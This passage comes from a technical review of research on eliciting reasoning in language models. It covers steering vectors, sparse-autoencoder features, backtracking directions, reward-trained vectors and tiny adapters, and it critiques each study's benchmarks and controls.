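Steering produced longer text and better answers than the direct prompt. Compared with the step-by-step prompt, it usually produced shorter text and somewhat worse answers, and Gemma 3 12B scored 22 points lower. An ordinary difference-of-averages vector did nearly as well as the more selective method on Llama 3.1 8B (68.4%) but barely changed Qwen3 4B's score (34.6%), so the selectivity seems to help.

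On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, steering brought little or no gain. He et al. attribute this to the task, since step-by-step prompting did not help either. A length limit may instead have cut the responses off. For three of the models, the prompted responses averaged between 495 and 510 tokens with little variation, and accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing. A distilled R1 model that wrote about 3,600 tokens per question did gain from reasoning, scoring 34.3% with direct answers, 41.4% with steering and 42.9% with its usual chain of thought.

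The edit works largely by changing how the answer begins. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first tokens without steering were "$", "16" and "12". With steering, the top token was "Let", a common opening for a worked solution. When He and colleagues delayed the single-feature edit by even a few tokens, most of the benefit disappeared. A useful comparison would be to start the answer with "Let" without changing the activations. If accuracy rose as much, the feature would do little more than set the opening word, and the gain would come from how the model ordinarily continues text that starts that way.

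He and colleagues argue that the feature tracks reasoning itself. It was less active when the prompt asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Next" but without any calculation. They also found that its activity did not predict whether an answer was correct, so they describe it as a signal of a reasoning mode. Even this link is weak, since the correlation between the feature's peak activity and the type of prompt was 0.14 across 200 problems, or about 2% of the variance.

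Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, worked with base models and let the push depend on the current activation. They trained a classifier f to estimate the probability that an activation came from a response with worked steps. Whenever that estimate fell below 0.5, they adjusted h in small steps to increase

log f(h) − λ × distance(h, h₀)

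where h₀ is the original activation and λ sets how strongly the method resists moving away from it. They stopped once the estimate passed 0.9. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B rose from 11.3% to 17.2%, and the best fixed vector reached 15.9%. Gemma 7B gained seven points, but Qwen1.5 4B and Phi-1.5 gained only two and one. When Wang and colleagues kept raising the strength of a fixed vector, the text broke down and accuracy fell below the unsteered level.

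These gains are small compared with those of He and colleagues, and most of the steered output apparently still lacked worked steps. GPT-4o rated the amount of reasoning in Mistral's responses from 0 to 1, and the average was only 0.27 at the strictest setting. Wang and colleagues say their method can unlock abilities from pretraining but cannot add new ones.

### Features that respond to phrases

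Sparse features may be prone to picking up the wording of reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simplified model. Reasoning text tends to repeat a few stock words, while its substance varies from problem to problem. Suppose a stock word contributes 1 in a single direction, and the substance contributes 0.1 in each of 100 other directions. Both have the same total energy, because the squares sum to 1. The sparsity penalty in the model shrinks every number by a fixed amount, say 0.2, and sets anything smaller to zero. This reduces the stock word's contribution to 0.8 and all 100 of the substance's contributions to zero.

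They then looked for this effect in six models, using the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that most activated it into web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active. For 248 of the others, Gemini 3 Pro wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. By this test, none of the 248 was specific to reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", similar to the "Let" that He and colleagues' steering produced.

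The test is very strict, giving Gemini up to ten rounds to find exceptions. It would be easier to interpret if some feature with an undisputed meaning had passed it. Ma and colleagues selected features by their activity in text, while He and colleagues selected them partly by their effect on answers, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They also don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features.

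Ma and colleagues' steering experiment is weak evidence either way. They amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. Accuracy on AIME was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. Accuracy on GPQA was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. They describe these changes as minimal or negative, but the fall to 13.6% is large and leaves accuracy well below chance. They tried only one steering strength, which may have damaged the model's output.

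### Backtracking, doubt and testing examples

Distilled R1 models offer more specific targets. Venhoff and colleagues compared five of them with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and used a larger share of them to backtrack, express uncertainty and try out examples. Both groups used similar shares to set up the problem and make deductions, so Venhoff and colleagues did not build vectors for those behaviours.

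They tested the other vectors on 50 new tasks with three distilled models. Adding a vector generally increased the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that behaviour. Most of the vectors also pointed in clearly different directions, so they do not all encode a general tendency to write more. They measured the share of text showing each behaviour but did not report whether the answers improved. Steering could easily make answers worse, for example if the model expresses doubt about correct answers more often.

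Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked where the backtracking direction comes from. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's text. The distilled model wrote chains of thought for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on these texts and computed one steering vector from each model's activations.

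They took the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. Vectors from this window worked better than those from the backtracking itself, and layer 10 of 32 worked best. They measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm".

| Source of the vector | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
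| Distilled model | Backtracks more | No backtracking |
| Base model | Backtracks more, to a similar degree | No backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the size of this model's residual stream, typically score within about 0.02 of zero. Some similarity is expected, since one model is a modified copy of the other. It is more surprising that a direction the base model already had can trigger a behaviour that the base model doesn't show.

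The base model's layer-10 vector must cause backtracking through the computation in later layers, rather than by directly raising the score of the token "Wait". When Ward and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vectors, the layer-10 vector gave no notable boost to "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did boost these tokens, but were worse at causing backtracking.

Ward and colleagues suggest that the steering vector represents a more abstract concept, which they could not identify. It may be doubt about the current line of thought. Representing doubt would help a base model predict what the writer of an argument will do next. Distillation could then have taught the model to respond to that signal by writing "Wait". If so, distillation "brought out" a signal learned in pretraining and "created" the response to it.

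This conclusion has several limits. The direction was present in much of the text, sometimes without backtracking, and was sometimes absent when the model did backtrack, so it can be only one part of the mechanism. The keyword measure would miss backtracking that a base model expressed in other words, such as "No, that's wrong". The study covers one pair of models, and the training was distillation, not reward training.

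Ward and colleagues also compared the backtracking vector with five other interventions: the average activation, random noise, amplified activations, and vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. It had a much larger effect than any of them. But random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, and the text remained coherent. Ward and colleagues did not explain this. Perhaps a model trained to notice when something has gone wrong also reacts to disturbed activations.

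### A direction between reasoning and recall

While the contrasts so far are between ways of responding, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) contrasted kinds of question in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. GPT-4o scored each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure reasoning. They averaged the activations at the last token separately for questions scoring above and below 0.5, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction also separated arithmetic problems from factual questions in other datasets and languages.

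They then added the vector for reasoning questions and subtracted it for recall questions, tuning the strengths on validation sets. On the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 9B rose from 29.2% to 44.7% and Llama 3 8B from 24.2% to 33.5%. On GSM8K, four base models gained between 0.8 and 4.1 points. These experiments show that the vector can be useful, but the experimenters relied on already knowing each question's type to decide whether to add or subtract it.

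A further test used 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Steering towards the label raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Accuracy could not have fallen, because every original answer was wrong. Guessing again would also have got some questions right, since each had at most ten options.

Hong and colleagues' best evidence that the direction reflects more than how a question looks comes from GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details. Steering away from "reasoning" hurt performance more on the new versions than on the originals, and steering only slightly away even raised accuracy on the originals a little. They infer that the models partly remember the originals from training. That is plausible, but if the new versions are also harder, any disturbance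 might hurt performance on them more.

### Steering that depends on the state of the solution

A fixed vector shifts a model's activations in the same way whether the model is setting up an equation or checking its last line. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) use different vectors at different points. They had Qwen3 models solve 200 calibration problems and found the places between steps where the next token was most uncertain. At each place, the model generated 32 possible next steps, and GPT-5.6 labelled each by whether it made real progress. They then subtracted the average activation of the unproductive steps from the activation of each productive step to get a set of directions.

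Clustering sorted the places into eight to ten groups with similar activations, each with four to eight vectors. When the model later reaches an uncertain point in a new problem, the method finds the most similar group, picks one of its vectors at random and adds it throughout the next step. It pushes harder when the model is more uncertain. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

| Benchmark | Pass@1, unsteered → steered | Pass@4, unsteered → steered |
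|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.5% → 95.2% | 97.2% → 98.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.3% → 70.0% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 42.5% → 48.3% | 53.3% → 66.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 54.0% → 57.6% | 70.7% → 76.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 53.9% → 55.8% | 65.2% → 68.8% |

AIME and HMMT have only 30 problems each, so the 13-point gains in pass@4 amount to four more problems solved. But the gains appear in models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and vectors from mathematics also helped a little with science and programming. The models could already reason before steering, so the method improves their choice of next step. Part of that improvement comes from outside the models, because GPT-5.6 determined what counted as progress.

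### From reasoning-like text to reasoning

A vector that makes a model write "Let me check" changes the text, but it may not improve the reasoning. To show that it does, an experimenter has to rule out simpler explanations, starting with the possibility that any change to the activations would have the same effect. Ward and colleagues' noise result shows that this is a real risk, as does *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered stories towards or away from social events. At one strength, a random direction lowered the measured rate by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. The intended vector still had a much larger effect, scoring 23.7 points above the random one when steering one way and 17.8 below it when steering the other. The study cautions that a single random direction is a limited control. Several random vectors of the same length, tuned with the same effort,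 would give a fairer baseline.

In a more demanding version of this test, Zhang and colleagues kept their vectors but shuffled which group of situations each set belonged to, so that the model was pushed just as hard but at the wrong moments. This lowered pass@4 by up to 5% in relative terms, more than removing any other component they tested, so the gains evidently depend on which vector the model gets and when.

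Extra tokens can help a model even when they are only dots, so steered responses should be compared with unsteered ones of similar length. Longer text can't explain the gains in Zhang et al. on AIME 2024, because the steered solutions were 3% to 4% shorter than the unsteered ones. He et al. gave Qwen3 4B a step-by-step prompt and removed the contributions of 25 reasoning-related features throughout the response. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1% even though the average length rose from 421 to 479 tokens, so longer text was not enough to maintain accuracy. Removing 25 unrelated features of similar size would show whether the damage is specific to reasoning, since a large enough disturbance anywhere could spoil arithmetic.

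Finally, accuracy has to improve on tasks that were not used to build or tune the vector. Steering with features that He and colleagues derived from GSM8K raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a logic task from 50.8% to 61.6%, but did not improve the 70B model, which already scored 94.0%. In *ChainSearch* (2026), steering along directions linked to correct reasoning on a synthetic task changed the length and format of the output but produced no consistent pattern of improvement. The study counts improved and worsened answers separately, which shows changes that can cancel out in an average. In some settings, more answers got worse than better.

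Even a vector that passes all these tests doesn't show how much of the text the model needed. Llama 3.3 70B solved 88.8% of the GSM8K problems with 53 tokens each when steered, and 96.1% with 268 tokens each when prompted. So for most of those problems, at least four-fifths of the prompted text was probably unnecessary.

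## How small a change turns a base model into a reasoning model

A vector that raises accuracy by a few points shows that steering can help, but not how much of a reasoning model's advantage the base model already had. Several teams have tried to measure this by making as small a change as possible and checking how close the model comes to a fully trained one. A common measure is the gap recovered:

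gap recovered = (accuracy with the small change − starting accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of the trained model − starting accuracy)

Suppose a base model scores 40%, the small change raises its score to 70%, and the trained model scores 80%. The change then recovers 30 of the 40 points, or 75% of the gap. A high percentage doesn't prove that the base model could already reason, because the change may carry information from the trained model. A poor prompt also makes a base model look worse than it is.

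### A base model with a reasoning model alongside

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues built a hybrid in which the base model writes every token while a reasoning model processes the same text and determines when to steer the base model. Training might teach a model how to do something, such as checking a result, or only when to do it. If the base model does well when another model controls the timing, it presumably already had the ability.

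The researchers first sorted reasoning steps into types. They collected reasoning models' responses to 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, split them into 430,122 sentences and averaged the activations over each sentence. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages, giving it only 5 to 50 features and letting at most three be active for any sentence. With so few features, it mostly grouped sentences with similar activations. Ten to twenty groups were enough, and a language model read examples from each group and named it.

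The smallest reasoning model had ten categories, including "Arithmetic Computation", "Answer Declarations" and "Action Step Specification", which covers sentences that announce the next step. One category was "Legal Findings and Conclusions", so the categories reflect subject matter as well as types of reasoning. They were fairly stable, with 93% matching between runs when the team retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points. A person who named 15 categories without seeing the language model's labels fully agreed with it on eight and partly on six. Where they differed, the person tended to name a topic ("Calculate physical properties") and the language model a mental operation ("Applying Known Formulas").

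Next, they fitted one steering vector to each category. They gave the base model the reasoning model's solutions to 9,794 questions, just over half of them from a mathematics dataset, and compared its top guess for each next token with the token that the reasoning model had written. They kept the positions where the two differed and trained the vectors to make the reasoning model's token more likely there. The change to the base model's activation h is

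h → h + α(h, c) · V_c

where V_c is the vector for category c, and α is a strength that a small network computes from h. Suppose the solution so far reads "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68". The base model's top guess might be "The", the start of a premature answer, where the reasoning model wrote "Adding". Training adjusts the vector so that "Adding" becomes more likely at this position, while also fitting thousands of other positions in the same category.

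When the hybrid solves a new problem, it makes the same comparison and steers the base model only where the two models disagree on the next token. There, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, the small network sets the strength, and the base model picks its token with the vector added.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied reward training directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Four were DeepSeek's distilled models, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the reward-trained models and 11% for the distilled ones. The 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, because the four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5%. The table gives the share of tokens the hybrid steered on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

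| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reward | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reward | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reward | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reward | 11.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Distillation | 15.8% | 12.0% |
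| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Distillation | 17.6% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Distillation | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Distillation | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 28.6% | 22.7% |

The reward-trained pairs needed steering at only 5% to 12% of tokens, or 10 to 24 tokens in a solution of 200.

In one example, the task was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model alone got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, called this an underestimate, and proposed trying specific values. It chose a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which give the correct answer, 17. Its doubt about the first answer is what well-timed steering should produce. But the text doesn't show where the three values came from. The expression 8x² − 8x + 1 is a shifted Chebyshev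 polynomial, which is standard in mathematics, so the model may well have recalled it instead of finding it by trial. It also didn't prove that 17 is the maximum.

### How much the timing explains

In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues tested whether timing matters by deliberately getting it wrong, using Qwen2.5 32B and QwQ-32B on MATH-500. The hybrid in that version also used a general vector, which they trained on random samples of the reasoning model's text to capture what its responses have in common, such as writing in the first person.

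| Setting | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector, plus random vectors in place of the category vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector, plus category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

The general vector alone produced almost two-thirds of the hybrid's gain, although it contains no information about which type of step should come next. Choosing the right category at the right moment added another 6.6 points compared with choosing at random. This somewhat supports the claim in the title, but less than the 91% suggests. The same base model scored 59.4% on MATH-500 in another of the paper's comparisons, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

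The October hybrid also had the advantage of trying several steering strengths at each position and keeping the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore influenced the choice of words as well as the timing. The 2026 version replaced this procedure with the small network that computes α.

The claim is also narrower in the 2026 version. In October, Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reasoning models in general mainly learn when to use skills they already have, and suggested that this might explain why distillation works so well. The distilled 32B model seemed to support this, since its hybrid rose from 59.4% to 74.6% on MATH-500, recovering 57% of the gap. On GSM8K the same hybrid recovered 82% of a gap of only 2.2 points. With the new method, the distilled pairs recover very little on average, and the claim about learning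 when to use existing skills now applies to reward-trained models. The October version presented QwQ-32B, the source of the 91%, as trained directly with rewards, but the 2026 version lists it as a mixture.

The low figure for distilled models doesn't prove that distillation teaches new skills. Distilled models copy R1's conversational style, so their phrasing will often differ from a base model's. With the distilled 14B model, 82% of the steered positions on MATH-500 belonged to "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers", which suggests that the vectors mostly changed style. The training solutions also stopped at 2,048 tokens, and R1-style solutions to hard problems are often longer.

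For the reward-trained models, 76% is high, but the reasoning model still supplies more than timing. Its gate opens wherever a better-trained model would have written something else. If the base model is about to write "17 × 4 = 58", the gate can open at the 5, which in effect catches the error. The vectors are also fitted to the reasoning model's next tokens, so they may contain habits that reward training created. In October, Venhoff and colleagues argued that 15 vectors hold too little information to dictate the right tokens for hundreds of different problems. This is a good argument against the vectors containing the answers, but a weaker one against their containing useful habits. The network that sets the vectors' strengths is not especially small either. The residual stream of Qwen2.5 32B has 5,120 numbers, so the network's first layer alone has about 2.6 million weights.

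Prompting may also account for some of the gap. The base model and the hybrid were told only to answer the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would have to come from the steering. But this means the measured gain from steering includes any gain that an ordinary step-by-step prompt would have produced. It would help to test the base model with that prompt, and to test it with the reasoning model writing the disputed tokens itself.

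All the benchmarks were mathematical, and Qwen's base models are unusually good at mathematics. The results support the claim that, when a reward-trained model intervenes at roughly one token in ten or fewer, these base models can carry out most of the remaining steps of a mathematical solution themselves.

### One vector trained by reward

A simpler method needs no second model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a model's residual stream at one layer and trained only that vector, with rewards for correct answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained on a lot of mathematics, the vector has 3,584 numbers. They repeated the experiment at each layer and with an instruction-tuned Llama model. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

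| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| One vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| One vector at the best layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Every row except the second uses random sampling. Removing that randomness improves accuracy without any training, closing two-thirds of the gap between the untrained model and the one with all its weights trained for Llama, and about a third for Qwen. Reward training may therefore work here partly by reducing randomness, so that the model chooses its own best guess more often.

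The last-layer vector is the easiest to understand because no further layers process it. Leaving aside a normalisation step, adding a vector s to the residual stream h changes the token scores, which come from the final matrix W, to

W(h + s) = Wh + Ws

Ws is the same at every position, so it always adds the same bonus or penalty to a given token's logit. A bonus raises the probability most for tokens that are already fairly likely. For example, a bonus of 2 raises a token's probability from 20% to 65%, but raises a token at 0.01% to only 0.07%.

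In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector boosted "To" the most, mainly as the first token of the response. Steering by He and colleagues had raised "Let" in a similar way, but they didn't test the effect of the word alone. Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the untrained model's response, changed nothing else, and gained 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Training on thousands of rewards evidently taught this vector mostly to begin the response with a word that usually leads into a worked solution.

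The second-to-last vector passes through one more layer than the last one and does better. To find which part of that layer it needs, Sinii and colleagues added it after the attention step, so that only the feed-forward step and the final matrix could use it. In Qwen, more than half of the gain remained. The rest came through one attention head (one of several units that each read earlier tokens in parallel), where the vector's contribution is the same whichever tokens the head reads. When they trained a new vector directly after the attention step, accuracy reached 38.8%. The vector therefore doesn't need to change how information moves between tokens in that layer.

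This vector also made the model more likely to write "To", symbols that begin a new line or a comment in Python code, and words such as "calculations" where it would have written "solution". Sinii and colleagues suggest that words like "calculations" may stop the model from finishing too early. The vectors at middle layers raised accuracy further, and nobody has yet traced how they work. The opening word alone can't account for their gains, because the best of them raised accuracy by about 26 points and the word by only 10 or 11.

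The results are less clear in Llama. Its last-layer vector only weakly favoured "Step" and "final", and gained 3 points. When the model always chose its most likely token, the vector gained essentially nothing (21.6% against 21.5%), and starting the response with "Step" did better. The second-to-last layer's vector kept about 70% of its gain without the attention step, but no single head accounted for the rest.

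Sinii and colleagues also moved sets of vectors, one per layer, between related models. If reward training strengthens directions that pretraining created, vectors trained on one model should also help related models. Vectors from the base Qwen2.5 1.5B raised the instruction-tuned version's score from 13.4% to 23.2%, close to the 23.8% it reached with its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B slightly lowered the score of the ordinary 7B instruction-tuned model.

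Llama's results depended on the prompt format. In R1's format, the base model's vectors raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 3.3% to 17.0%. In a format with Llama's usual chat markers, the same vectors left the score at about 12%, while the instruction-tuned model's own vectors raised it to 26.1%. An instruction-tuned model that scores 3.3% probably handles the format badly, so much of the gain from the base model's vectors may have come from help with presenting an answer.

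### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. They started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to train a model with limited computing resources. LoRA keeps each weight matrix W it adapts fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to give W + AB. Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million values in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

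Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the structure that W already has. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output with some strength. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest pieces and remixes them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

V contains the two input directions, U the two output directions, and Σ their strengths. Each P is a fixed 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers, and training changes only v₁ to v_u. For example, if u = 1, P₁ has rows (1, 2) and (0, −1), and training sets v₁ to 0.1, the remixing matrix has rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0, −0.1). Different weight matrices can share the same values of v, so a few trained numbers can adjust the whole network.

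Training 13 parameters with a reward for correct answers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Training 120 raised it to 95%, and training just one added about four points. Training the model to imitate written solutions helped much less at the same sizes, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Imitation worked best with at least a million parameters.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per response, so four responses to a question provide at most four bits. A model trained by imitation has to fit every token of the solution, including arbitrary choices of wording, because nothing marks which tokens matter. That is more information than a very small update can store.

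The small size of the change is the best argument that the ability was already present. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each come to 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That is far too little to contain a method for reading word problems and doing arithmetic, so nearly all of the method must already have been in the weights. Morris and colleagues propose that the model had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, perhaps towards longer responses. But the starting model was instruction-tuned and already solved three-quarters of the problems, so this result is about a model that could reason quite well before the experiment.

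A later table in the same paper lists the same model's GSM8K score before training as 88.2% instead of 76%. The table's rows for untrained and fully trained models come from earlier work by Zeng and colleagues, whose different prompts and evaluation settings probably explain the gap. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters adds 3.6 points, reaching 91.8%. So a different prompt or set-up might produce most of the 15-point gain without training, for example by getting the model to answer in a form that the checker accepts.

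The harder benchmarks in that table leave more room for improvement. Here the models trained on difficult problems from a broader mathematics dataset.

| Starting model | Trained parameters | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| | 13 | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| | 196 | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| | All 7.6 billion | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 13.3% | 37.2% |
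| | 196 | 20.0% | 43.7% |
| | 392 | 26.7% | 52.8% |
| | 100,352 | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| | All 7.6 billion | 40.0% | 59.5% |

With 13 trained parameters, the instruction-tuned model recovers about two-thirds of the average gain from full training. The mathematical model needs more, and on AIME it recovers only half the gain with 392. Full training may therefore teach it something that doesn't fit into a very small update. But the difference between 26.7% and 40.0% on AIME is only four problems, and scores do not rise steadily with the number of trained parameters. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.7% with 504 trained parameters, 10.0% with 129,024 and 15.0% with full training.

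Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same result, and they barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would make its ability unusually easy to bring out. They also found that larger models needed smaller updates. They limit their conclusions to mathematics.

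### A rank-1 adapter trained by imitation

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used ordinary LoRA at its smallest setting, rank 1, in which A and B are single vectors. They trained the adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 of R1's responses, so this was distillation without any reward. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, which could still be several million.

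| Benchmark | Start | Rank-1 adapter | All weights | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter can change a model in more ways than the hybrids' steering vectors can, which may help explain why these figures differ from the 11% that the hybrids recovered for distilled models. A hybrid adds one of a few vectors at a single layer, while the adapter modifies seven matrices in each of 64 layers and responds to the input at every one. The starting model was also instruction-tuned, and the fully trained model in the comparison learned from only 1,000 examples, compared with DeepSeek's 800,000, so it was easier to match. The results agree well with those of Morris and colleagues, who found that imitation needs updates of about this size. A small update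 can therefore be enough for distillation too, though an update of 13 numbers apparently is not.

A rank-1 adapter is also convenient to study, because its activity in each matrix is a single number per token. Ward and colleagues recorded all 448 of these numbers and had a language model describe the text that made each one large. One responded to "Wait", and another to single-letter variables and exponents. They responded to reasoning phrases, mathematical symbols and answers more often than the model's ordinary neurons did. When the researchers switched off all the adapter's changes to feed-forward matrices, performance fell sharply, and on one of the three benchmarks it was worse than the starting model's. When they switched off the changes to attention instead, the model still did better than the starting model.

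They also tried steering with the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. They had to use more than 50 times the normal strength to see an effect, and the model then tended to backtrack constantly. A direction that responds to "Wait" may only indicate that the model is backtracking, whereas the vector that Ward, Lin and colleagues took from a base model could cause it.

### Attention heads that appear after training

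Studies of small updates suggest that training mostly uses what the base model already has. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) describe new attention heads that emerge during training, which sounds like the opposite. They compared Qwen math models before and after distillation, imitation and reward training.

For each model, they looked for a circuit, the set of components that matters most for a given output. They ran the model on two versions of a text. They then scored each connection between components by multiplying how much the sending component's output changed between the versions by how sensitive the final prediction was to that change, and kept the highest-scoring connections. A head counted as emergent if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

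Distillation and imitation added many heads, and most of those that imitation added stayed until the end of training. The distilled model's circuit also kept about two-thirds of the original heads. Reward training added few heads, which came and went as the reward rose and fell, and only a small set remained at the end. Park and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly re-optimises existing pathways, while distillation and imitation add new ones. That division resembles the one in the 2026 version of the hybrid study. It was less clear in a small Llama model, where reward training also activated many heads in its later stages.

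"New" here means newly important, since training adds no heads to the model. A head can enter the circuit because its own weights changed, because its input changed, or because its score rose just above the threshold. Park and colleagues also used different texts for the two models. For the trained model, the main text opened in R1's style ("Okay, so I have this problem") and the contrasting text in the original model's style. For the original model, they swapped the styles. A head that responds to R1's phrasing could therefore count as emergent even if it does no mathematics.

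Park and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by setting the outputs of about 5 to 10 at a time to zero in a distilled model.

| Heads switched off | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| Emergent heads | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Heads found only in the original model's circuit | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
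| Heads for trivia questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

The smaller model got worse without its emergent heads, but on AMC, another American mathematics competition, it lost more without the original model's heads. The larger model did better on AIME without its emergent heads, and improved by about as much without either of the other sets. If the emergent heads were the core of a new ability, removing them should have clearly lowered scores, and by more than removing other heads. After imitation training, switching off about ten emergent heads drove scores close to zero, but switching off the trivia heads did the same in the smaller distilled model, so a collapse alone doesn't show that a set of heads is specific to reasoning. Switching off random sets of heads of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

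### Few parameters, large changes in computation

These findings are compatible, because a small change in parameters can cause a large change in what a model computes. Imagine a program that contains two complete methods, A and B, and returns

(1 − s) × A(x) + s × B(x)

Changing s from 0 to 1 alters one number but replaces all of method A with method B. The size of the change limits how much information training added, and in this example it correctly rules out that training created method B. But it doesn't measure how different B is from A. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers can also have a large effect, because they adjust matrices throughout the network and so affect nearly every activation.

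Small differences grow further during generation. A model that starts with "To" instead of a number may go on to write hundreds of tokens of working, which can let it solve problems it can't solve in a single pass, as in the five-ball experiments. A vector that does little more than choose the first word can therefore switch a model from computing its answer in a single pass to computing it over many tokens.

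Two changes that give the same accuracy may work in different ways. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained at many different layers gave similar accuracy. But when the effect of an early vector reached a later layer, it pointed in a quite different direction from the vector trained there. TinyLoRA shows that a very small update can be enough, but it does not establish whether ordinary reward training, which can change billions of weights, finds the same solution.

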